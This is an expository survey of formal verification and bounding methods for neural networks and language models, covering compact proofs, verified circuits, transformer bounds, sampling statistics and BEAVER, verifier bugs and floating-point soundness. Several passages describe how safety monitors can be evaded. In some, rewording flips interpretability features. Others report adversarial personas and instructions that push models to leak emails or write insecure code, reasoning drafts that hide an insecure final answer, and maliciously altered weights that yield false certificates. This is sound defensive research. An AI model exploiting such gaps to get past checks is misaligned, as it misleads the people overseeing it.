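An explanation of a network never accounts for every weight. Gross and colleagues call the unexplained part "noise", and a proof has to assume that it does as much harm as possible. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5 and a hundred unexplained terms can each change this lead by up to 0.01. If their signs are random, the total change is usually around 0.1, which is too small to change the answer. But in the worst case the terms all reduce the lead, by a total of 1, so the proof fails.

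The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. The matrix that determines attention in these models is a product of four smaller matrices. Its main component is about 620 times as large as the next one, so a proof that simplifies the whole product loses little. A shorter proof would simplify the four factors individually, but its error bound would have to allow for their errors reinforcing each other in the worst possible way. That bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee on accuracy worthless.

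Multiplying out the matrices shows that the errors don't reinforce each other, but the shorter proof was supposed to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why noise stays small. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about the typical case, which would no longer be proofs. I think this is the main obstacle to using compact proofs on large models, because they have many more layers and much more that nobody can explain.

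### Proofs for other networks

The models that Gross and colleagues studied had no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of ordinary neurons that make up much of a language model. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network that has one. The network adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. They found that its 512 neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up thin rectangles. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so they could bound the error of each rectangle without trying any inputs.

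The proved bounds on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the part of the calculation, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. A bound below 1 shows that the explanation captures something real, but these bounds are at least ten times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues explain that places where the rectangles are too dense partly make up for gaps nearby, and they know of no quick way to include this in the proof.

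Bounds can also help researchers choose between explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a case in which two groups published contradictory explanations of the same model, both of which looked valid. They consider compact proofs a promising way to judge such explanations, because the method favours both accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi had contributed to one of the proofs in the original study. Wu and colleagues later found that, for networks of this kind, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

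People had to write all of these proofs by hand for one type of model and one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how a program could construct them from a *crosscoder*, a second network that describes the activity in many layers as a combination of shared features. The proof bounds the error one layer at a time. A layer with Lipschitz constant K can multiply the error so far by up to K, and the crosscoder's inaccuracy adds more. With K = 3 and an added error of 0.1 per layer, the bounds after the first four layers are 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0.

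The bounds from current crosscoders are too loose to guarantee anything about complete models, but they are informative for single MLP layers. Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron at once. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, a crosscoder trained to avoid such overlaps retained about 60 percent of the layer's performance, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary one.

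Some properties of a transformer are easier to prove than its accuracy. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) proves that, after a certain fixed text, no added text up to a given length can change a one-layer transformer's output. The proof covers every possible addition without listing them.

### Circuits that provably match the network

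Many explanations in mechanistic interpretability identify a *circuit*, a small part of a network that supposedly performs some task. Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network and comparing the circuit's output with the full network's on sample inputs. The circuit is therefore a surrogate for the network, and without a proven bound on its error, it may be a poor approximation even on inputs close to the samples.

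Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how often this happens. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance in a region around the samples. To find a circuit, they start with the full network and try to remove its parts one by one. A part stays out only if the proof still succeeds. For comparison, they ran the same search with sample inputs in place of the proof:

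| Images | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Average size, sampled and proved | Average time, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 parts | 0.23 s and 50 min |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 parts | 0.31 s and 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 parts | 0.11 s and 17 min |
| Taxiway views | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 parts | 0.01 s and 3 min |

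All the proved circuits match throughout the region by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so the main drawback is computing time.

Removing parts one by one doesn't always give the smallest circuit. If one part adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing either one breaks the match, but removing both changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search can't miss such a group if adding parts to a matching circuit never breaks the match. They also show that this condition holds, roughly, if the circuit has to match the network even when the parts outside it take any values they could take for inputs in the region, instead of always being zero.

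These experiments used image networks small enough for current verifiers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with pretrained transformers by proving narrower claims, for example that an attention head keeps focusing on the same words when the input changes slightly.

### Testing the stand-ins used to interpret language models

Researchers often explain a layer of a language model using a replacement network trained to imitate it. A *sparse autoencoder*, for example, reproduces the layer's activity using a small number of features that people can label, such as "growing a pathogen". Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether these features stay the same when the wording changes. In GPT-2, an early language model, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only about 11 of the 20 strongest features in place, averaged over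 the layers, and rephrasing the whole sentence could leave about 5. A safety monitor that relies on these features could therefore block a request in one wording and allow it in another.

Stable features don't by themselves make the replacement trustworthy, since one that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable. Ladner and Althoff therefore bound the largest difference between the replacement's output and the real layer's over a region of possible activity. In GPT-2, both the lower bound from attacks and the upper bound from a verifier rise in later layers, so the replacements become less accurate there, and the verifier's looseness can't be the only cause of the higher upper bounds.

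Training the replacement with the verifier's bounds in the loss reduced the proved difference by about 90 percent for one layer, but only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features provably stayed in place. The language model itself may be part of the reason, since its next-word prediction changed for 21 percent of the single-synonym substitutions.

Each of these proofs covers one layer and a region around activations that the researchers computed from altered sentences. To guarantee the result for every allowed rewording, a verifier would have to track the whole set of rewordings through all the earlier layers, which current verifiers can't do for a full language model.

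## Bounds for language models

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a special end token. Most current language models are transformers with billions of parameters. The verifiers described so far cannot bound the answers of such a model, partly because of its size.

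### Why the methods for small classifiers don't carry over

GPU memory already limits bound propagation on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two GPUs and assembled each layer only while computing its bounds. This cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks without changing the bounds. But language models are several orders of magnitude larger. Ladner and colleagues describe a VNN-COMP benchmark of transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times as large.

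Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU layer. To decide how much one token should draw on another, a transformer computes a list of numbers for each of them, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. In an ordinary layer, one factor of every product is a fixed weight. In attention, both factors depend on the input. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, the two best linear lower bounds on their product are

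xy ≥ x + y − 1 and xy ≥ −x − y − 1.

At x = y = 0, both give −1, although the product is 0. Over the same range, the upper line for a ReLU is off by at most half as much. A single attention score in GPT-2 sums 64 such products.

The transformer then turns the scores into shares of attention with an exponential function, which magnifies uncertainty. Suppose a token attends to two others, and the verifier can prove only that the difference between their scores is between −2 and 2. The first of those two could then receive anywhere from 12 to 88 percent of the attention.

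Text also has no natural equivalent of changing every pixel by at most 2/255. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every possible text, and there are far too many to list. The paper also argues against limiting the model's Lipschitz constant. Such a limit concerns distances between token embeddings rather than differences between texts, and a low limit would prevent the model from switching its attention sharply from one token to another, even though adding the word "not" to a sentence should often change the answer completely.

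A language model can give many different answers to the same prompt, so a useful property is a statement about probability, for example that an answer to the prompt follows a rule with a probability of at least 90 percent.

Finally, nobody has a formula for "harmful", so researchers use a *judge* instead, a program that checks whether an answer complies. The judge may be a list of forbidden strings, a tool that looks for bugs in code, a small classifier or another language model. Every bound therefore applies to the judge's output.

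### How far direct bounds on transformers have come

Several verifiers for transformers use *zonotopes*, which describe each number in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the small two-input network from the earlier sections, x₁ and x₂ are such unknowns, so x₂ can cancel when the verifier adds the hidden neurons. The verifier replaces each nonlinear step with a straight line plus a new unknown for the error. A ReLU whose input z lies between −2 and 2 becomes 0.5z + 0.5 + 0.5e, with e between −1 and 1. This gives y ≤ 3 for the small network, the same upper bound as linear relaxation.

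Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, extended zonotopes to regions that limit both the change in each input and the total change across all inputs. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, proposed two families of linear bounds for the products in attention. These bounds have adjustable parameters, much like the free slopes in α-CROWN.

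The properties that people have checked are still modest:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier in VNN-COMP | About 4,000 | The label stays the same throughout a box of sentence embeddings |
| Image transformers in VNN-COMP | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| BERT-tiny, which judges the tone of a sentence | 4.4 million | The label stays the same if the embeddings change slightly |
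| GPT-2 | 124 million | The most likely next token stays the same if the embeddings change slightly |

The proof in the first row does not cover the language model that produces the embeddings. The second benchmark uses deliberately shallow and narrow transformers, with two or three layers and a simpler replacement for one standard component.

The last two rows come from *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. For GPT-2, the researchers tested 50 texts at each of three radii and certified 40 percent of them at a radius of 0.002, with a safety margin multiplied by 2. Multiplying the margin by 1.5 instead raised the rate to 54 percent, but some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, they found no wrong certificates in 450 checks on the two models. These checks are good evidence that the margin is large enough, but a sound verifier needs a proof that it always is.

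The radius also limits the GPT-2 result. Each token has one fixed embedding, so a small enough region around a text's embeddings contains no other text, and a certificate for that region doesn't cover even one typing error or synonym substitution.

Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen of the NeuralSAT team proposed ZonoGPT in 2026 as a step towards verifying large GPT models. Researchers have proved stronger claims about toy transformers, and *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) adds explanations that a solver can check. For models in everyday use, the available bounds come from running the model rather than from following a region of inputs through its layers.

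### What 3,000 clean samples prove

Suppose a team draws 3,000 prompts at random, runs the model once on each, and the judge finds no violations. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5 percent for p = 0.001. A higher failure rate would make the result even less likely, so the team can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1 percent.

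If n samples contain no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so an upper bound of 0.01 percent requires 30,000 samples. If some samples fail, the team can use a *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which is the range of failure rates reasonably compatible with the number observed. One failure in 3,000 samples raises the upper bound from about 0.1 percent to about 0.16 percent.

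The calculation doesn't depend on the model's size or structure, but it assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as real use. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test prompts, or 1 percent, are attempts to trick the model. If the model passes all 30, the upper bound on its failure rate for such attempts is still 9.5 percent. If half the prompts in real use are such attempts, the overall failure rate could be nearly 5 percent.

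The team also has to count every test it runs. If it tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one shows no failures. Releasing that version and reporting only its test would be misleading.

If the judge misses half of all violations, 3,000 clean samples only cap the true violation rate at 0.2 percent. Even a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 1,000 bad answers a day for a service that gives a million.

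### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can also establish local robustness for a classifier that is too large for a verifier. *Randomized smoothing* creates many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning label has probability p > 0.5, this combined classifier keeps its answer for every change to the input of length less than

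R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here length means straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula works because changing the input shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. After a shift of length r, the winning label still has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This bound stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

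The certificate uses a lower limit on p estimated from samples, so it holds only with a chosen confidence. If 3,000 noisy copies of an input all get the same label, p is at least 0.999 with 95 percent confidence, which gives a radius of 3.09σ. More noise would increase the radius but also make inputs harder to recognise.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one, so users have to run the network many times for each answer. If the noise is added to embeddings, they also have to work out which changes in the text a given radius covers.

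In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a certificate for text that is based on deleting tokens instead of adding noise. Their filter checks the prompt and every version of it with up to d tokens cut from the end, and rejects the prompt if it flags any version as harmful. If the filter flags a harmful request on its own, it also rejects that request with any ending of up to d tokens added, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. But checking more versions gives the filter more chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake.

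### Searching the tree of possible answers

A language model computes a probability for every token, but estimates based on ordinary sampling don't use these probabilities. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses them to bound the probability that a model's answer to a single prompt complies with a rule. These bounds are certain instead of 95 percent likely.

BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way. At any moment, the tree has three kinds of leaf:

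- complete answers that comply
- complete answers that violate the rule
- unresolved leaves, which are mostly unfinished answers

The lower bound on the probability of compliance is the total probability of the complying answers. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the violating answers. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the unfinished answers, which might still comply or violate.

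The verifier always takes the unresolved leaf with the highest probability. If that leaf is a complete answer, the judge checks it without running the model. If it's unfinished, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all its continuations. This is a form of branch and bound, with partial answers in place of input regions.

For example, suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3, and C with probability 0.1. After A, the answer ends with probability 0.9, and that answer complies with the rule. After B, the answer ends with probability 0.8, and that answer violates the rule.

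| Run of the model | What the verifier learns | Bounds on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty answer | A has 0.6, B has 0.3, C has 0.1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2. After A | The answer "A" has 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and complies | 0.54 to 1 |
| 3. After B | The answer "B" has 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and violates the rule | 0.54 to 0.76 |

The remaining 0.22 consists of longer answers that start with A (0.06) or B (0.06) and all answers that start with C (0.1). Even if all of these answers comply, the model fails a requirement that at least 90 percent of answers comply.

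Users choose a *tolerance* ε, and BEAVER stops once no unresolved leaf has a probability above ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one partial answer per run can meet this condition in fewer runs. Any such method has to expand every partial answer with a probability above ε. Always expanding the most likely leaf means expanding only these partial answers, because a partial answer is never more likely than its beginning. With a tolerance of 0.1, the example needs three runs, for the empty answer, A and B.

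The theorem doesn't guarantee that BEAVER settles a requirement as fast as possible. If it had expanded B before A, the upper bound would have dropped to 0.76 after two runs. But the locations of violations aren't known in advance. Wadhwa and colleagues tried a rule that favours parts of the tree where violations have already appeared. It took 1.3 to 1.7 times as many model runs and changed the number of prompts that failed the requirement by at most two in 300.

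Current models have vocabularies of around 150,000 tokens, too many to check in full at each step. BEAVER therefore keeps at most the 500 most likely continuations and adds the probability of the others to the unresolved share. The bounds remain valid, and the discarded probability averaged about 0.02 or less. To save more work, the verifier can stop early on a branch when later tokens can't undo a violation. For instance, if the rule forbids a certain command, any answer that begins with that command violates the rule.

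### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with public weights, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the first, the model receives a list of five people with their email addresses and a request for a sixth person's address. A judge checks the output for any of 3,294 addresses from the archive of the former energy company Enron. In the second, the model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure, and the judge is a set of rules for detecting insecure code. In the third, the model completes a sentence chosen to provoke toxic language, and the judge is a small classifier called Detoxify. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined these requests with instructions that push the model to misbehave.

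A prompt counts as safe if at least 90 percent of the answers comply, and as risky otherwise. The table shows how many prompts BEAVER proved risky, proved safe and left undecided, in that order:

| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
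| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across the five models, BEAVER left 6 percent of the email prompts, 46 percent of the code prompts and 21 percent of the toxicity prompts undecided. Model size had little to do with the results. Qwen3-4B was the safest model on toxic language, but on insecure code it did about as badly as Gemma-3-12B.

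Checking a prompt took about two minutes for the code and toxicity tasks. With 32 prompts running at once, a full set of 300 took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or on two processors for the largest model. On the toxicity task, running the judge took 73 percent of that time.

A smaller tolerance leaves fewer prompts undecided but requires many more runs. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the number of undecided prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of runs per prompt from 219 to 6,126.

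Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws complete answers at random. The sampling verifier adds the probability of each new complying answer to the lower bound and subtracts that of each new violating answer from the upper bound. On toxic language, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the runs. On insecure code, it proved only 1.2 times as many. On email addresses, the two were about equal, though the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many runs.

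The factor of 7.6 exaggerates the advantage over ordinary testing, because the sampling verifier also has to produce bounds that hold with certainty. A repeated answer doesn't tighten those bounds, and when there are thousands of possible answers, each new one tightens them very little. An ordinary statistical test only counts violations. The limit of 2,500 runs per prompt is enough for 78 answers of 32 tokens, and if only 30 percent of those comply, the true compliance rate is almost certainly below 90 percent. BEAVER's advantage over such a test is that its verdict has no statistical error.

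For very strict requirements, sampling is the better method. In the toxicity task, BEAVER's bounds were 0.2 to 0.4 apart on average, depending on the model, so BEAVER could almost never show that a model complies at least 99.9 percent of the time. Sampling supports that claim with 95 percent confidence if 3,000 random answers to the same prompt all comply.

### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

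Users can phrase a request in too many ways to check them all, so Wadhwa and colleagues use a random sample. They define a distribution of prompts, draw 300, count how many BEAVER proves risky, and compute a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval. For Qwen3-4B and email addresses, BEAVER proved 153 of the 300 prompts risky, so with 95 percent confidence it would prove between 45 and 57 percent of the distribution risky.

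For every model, at least 42 percent of the email prompts and 27 percent of the code prompts in the distribution are risky, with 95 percent confidence for each figure. On toxic language, the lower limits are 14 and 26 percent for the two Qwen3 models and between 83 and 90 percent for the other three.

Only the lower end of each interval is informative about the true share of risky prompts, because undecided prompts may be risky too. On insecure code, BEAVER proved 103 of Qwen3-4B's prompts risky and left 143 undecided, so up to 82 percent of the sample could be risky. The certificate is therefore much more useful for showing that a model is unsafe than for showing that it is safe.

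The percentages also depend on how the researchers built the distribution. They wrote one to ten personas for each task, such as a tool that restores damaged databases. They also wrote sentences like "Do not redact the email address", each of which had a 5 percent chance of being added at every opportunity. Ordinary users rarely write such prompts, so the failure rate in everyday use could be much lower. Like any failure rate, the certificate gives little protection against attackers, who don't pick prompts at random.

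Wadhwa and colleagues used the same combination to study models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task, then bounded the probability of a compliant answer after each chain. When the reasoning included a decision to refuse a request for toxic text, the answer was provably risky in only 3 to 6 percent of cases. On the code task, the reasoning often contained a draft that the judge accepted, yet the final answer was provably risky for 22 percent of these drafts with one model and 49 percent with the other. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, so somebody who read only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

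### Short answers, open weights and fallible judges

Answers in these experiments were limited to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. BEAVER treats an answer that reaches the limit as complete, so a "safe" verdict does not cover anything the model would write beyond that limit.

Longer answers are hard to bound because the probability spreads over too many possible answers. Suppose a model always has two equally likely next tokens. After ten tokens, there are 1,024 partial answers, each with a probability just below 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER stops at this point, after 1,023 runs, and if no answer is complete yet, the bounds are still 0 and 1. Refusals caused a similar problem because a model can phrase them in many ways. One of the reasoning models decided to refuse in 301 of its chains on the toxicity task, but BEAVER could prove safety for only one of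 the answers that followed.

The method requires the probabilities of the model's next tokens, so outsiders can apply it to models with public weights but not to a model they can only reach through a company's service. Developers can use it on their own models before release. The bounds hold only when tokens are sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities. Many services adjust these probabilities to make answers more or less varied, and the bounds don't apply to those settings.

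All the bounds depend on the judge. In the email task, the judge doesn't distinguish between an address the model memorised and one it guessed from the five examples in the prompt. Guessing is often easy when a company builds its addresses from employees' names. The proof that a model produces a listed address in more than 10 percent of its answers is correct either way, but the model has leaked private training data only if it memorised the addresses.

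## Checking the verifier and the deployed program

A reported proof can be wrong because the verifier, which often has tens of thousands of lines of code, contains a bug. It can also fail to hold for the deployed program because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the program rounds its results.

If a verifier wrongly reports that a property is refuted, the team can easily expose the mistake by trying the supposed counterexample. When it wrongly reports that a property is proved, the team will learn of the mistake only if somebody finds a real counterexample, and a team that already has a proof has little reason to keep looking.

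### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP don't know the right answer to most of their tasks. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the other tool's proof is wrong. If it is invalid or missing, the tool that reported the violation is wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted these incorrect results on the 3,373 tasks of the regular track:

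| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on chatbot and medical text, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on chatbot and medical text, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted handwriting, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Generators of road images |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

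The other five tools had none.

The counts of incorrect results combine false proofs with faulty counterexamples, which do much less harm because they waste an engineer's time without giving anyone false confidence. David Shriver, who built Agate, reports that a last-minute bug in the code for writing out counterexamples made them invalid. On the chatbot and medical texts, 662 of the properties are false and Agate had 661 incorrect results, so it probably found the violations but reported them badly.

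A low count of incorrect results is only weak evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox had two incorrect results and 204 accepted proofs, but its developer calls those proofs unsound.

False proofs can also go unnoticed when counterexamples are hard to find. On a benchmark of 200 robustness properties for image transformers, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs of all 200, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the competition was unlikely to expose a false one.

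### Tasks with known answers

Edoardo Manino built the SAT ReLU benchmark from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution. Each formula becomes a small network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For example, a neuron for the condition "a or b or not c" can compute ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A second output excludes inputs strictly between 0 and 1, for instance by using x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The property is false exactly when the formula has a solution, so the right answer to every task is known in advance.

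Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right. But these networks have a single hidden layer, so the benchmark can't reveal a bug in, say, the code for convolutional layers.

SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples, uses deeper networks. α,β-CROWN, whose developers designed the benchmark, found valid counterexamples for 45 of the 60 tasks, and Vibecheck found them for 39. PyRAT found them for only seven but had no incorrect results, because it left the other false properties undecided.

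Another test in ACT doesn't require known answers. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results fall within the computed bounds. Suppose a verifier computes an upper bound of 1.5 for the first hidden neuron of the small two-input network. Running the network at (1, 1), where the neuron outputs 2, would expose the bug even if the verifier's final verdict happened to be right. The test can miss bugs that affect only unsampled inputs.

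### When the deployed program rounds

Most networks calculate with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold 24 binary digits. The number 16,777,216 is 2^24. Adding 1 gives a number with 25 binary digits, so the program rounds it back to 16,777,216. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

In 64-bit arithmetic, both results are 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the number format and the order of the additions. Hardware that splits a long sum into parallel parts may change that order from one run to the next.

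Careful verifiers account for their own rounding errors, for instance by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Their bounds then contain the exact result, but may not contain the result the deployed program computes. A verifier that uses 64-bit arithmetic can correctly prove that the sum above is 1, while a 32-bit program returns 0.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier practically sound if its bounds hold for whatever the deployed program returns. They tested several well-known verifiers on networks designed to mislead them, and every verifier could certify a network that misbehaved once deployed. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the verified network and the deployed one are different mathematical functions.

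Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false robustness certificates from a certifier whose code is formally verified and which calculates with exact fractions. For three ordinary, unaltered image classifiers, false certificates existed at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the usual radii, the search found none for ordinary test images. With maliciously altered weights, it refuted between 0.25 and 7.9 percent of the certificates, depending on the model. The altered models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so a user would hardly have noticed.

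Rounding is therefore a much bigger concern for a team that downloads weights from a stranger than for one that trains its own network. But a certificate based on a Lipschitz constant usually leaves a lot of slack, which can absorb small rounding errors, while the tight bounds of a complete verifier leave less.

### Proofs that include rounding

One answer is to verify the actual program. Manino and colleagues wrote networks and parts of networks as C code and gave them to eight software verifiers of the kind that compete in SV-COMP. For example, such a tool can catch a rounding problem in the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). The function always rises with x in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof in exact arithmetic that it never falls would therefore not hold for the program.

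The verifiers did badly on the 912 test programs, the largest of which had 170,000 parameters. On average, they gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the programs and an incorrect one on 3 percent, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Supplying code for mathematical functions such as tanh, which many of the verifiers don't fully support, made little difference.

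Murray's method is much faster because it keeps the calculation in real numbers and adds a separate bound on the rounding error. Suppose the right label leads by 1.0, the lead has a Lipschitz constant of 3, and the radius is 0.3. In exact arithmetic, the lead can fall by at most 0.9, which leaves 0.1. Suppose also that rounding can change the lead by up to 0.02 at the original image and up to 0.02 at any altered image. The method subtracts both, because the measured lead of 1.0 may also be slightly too high. The remaining 0.06 is positive, so the certificate also holds for the program.

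The check takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. It lost few certificates on most of the models Murray tested. It lost more on CIFAR-10, but comparing the 32-bit network with a 64-bit version before deployment recovered most of the loss. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the image models and took more than ten times as long.

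The method covers only fully connected networks with simple activation functions such as ReLU. Its error bounds grow too large to certify anything useful in 16-bit arithmetic, which many AI chips use to save time. Developers can also change the program to simplify the proof. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point and makes rounding errors easier to bound.

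### Counterexamples near the boundary

Rounding also makes some counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions in the property file to within a small tolerance, which could slightly enlarge the input region. The output of the small network never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, but at (1.0001, 1), just outside the region, it is 2.0002. The organisers might therefore have had to accept both one tool's proof that "y is at most 2" and another tool's counterexample.

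In 2026, the input had to lie exactly inside the region. The organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ only on the output. For the small network, the rule works like this:

| Property | Submitted input | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| y is at most 1.5 | (1, 1) | 2 | Exact violation: full points, and any proof by another tool is wrong |
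| y is at most 2.00005 | (1, 1) | 2 | Valid within tolerance: full points, but proofs by other tools stand |
| y is at most 2 | (1.0001, 1) | 2.0002 | Incorrect, because the input is outside the region |

The rule prevents a counterexample that narrowly fails from counting against a correct proof. It also avoids penalizing a tool whose counterexample is valid in exact arithmetic but narrowly fails because of rounding in ONNX Runtime. The compromise, shown in the second row, is that a tool can get full points for "refuting" a true property.

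Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that inputs extremely close to the boundary may still change category depending on the details of the calculation. Outside a competition, engineers should run the counterexample on the deployed program, because its behaviour is what matters.

### Certificates that a small program can check

Proving a whole verifier correct is rarely feasible, because the code is long and heavily optimised. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the alternative, in which the verifier outputs a *proof certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. Only the checker then has to be correct, because it should reject the certificate if a bug in the verifier leads to a false proof.

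Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, designed a format for verifiers that split problems on neurons. The certificate lists the cases in which the verifier finished. For the property "y is at most 2.5", which branch and bound proved for the small network in three cases, the main part would be:

```
(assert (or
  (and (< N_1 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (< N_2 0))
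  (and (>= N_1 0) (>= N_2 0))))
```

N_1 and N_2 are the inputs to the two hidden neurons, so `(< N_1 0)` is the case where the first neuron is off. The checker reads the weights from the network file and checks that the cases cover every on/off pattern, in case the verifier skipped one. It then runs a solver on each case to determine whether any input in that case could violate the property. If a case leaves some neurons undecided, the solver has to cover both states of each.

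The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports tests on 400 true robustness properties of 16 networks with up to 3,920 neurons. With NeuralSAT as the verifier, 363 properties were proved and checked within 1,000 seconds, compared with 70 for Marabou and its own checker. The certificates averaged 95 cases with NeuralSAT and 230 with α,β-CROWN, though the largest had more than 10,000. Duong and colleagues report that on 54 problems Marabou had proved, the slowest check took 38 seconds with the new checker and 785 with Marabou's.

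Marabou's certificates, introduced in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), contain more detail, so the checker needs only simple arithmetic. In the last of the three cases above, y = 2x₁, so a counterexample would need 2x₁ > 2.5. The certificate can supply the multiplier 2 for the condition x₁ ≤ 1. The checker multiplies and gets 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts 2x₁ > 2.5. If rounding led the verifier to a wrong conclusion, this step fails and the user gets a warning.

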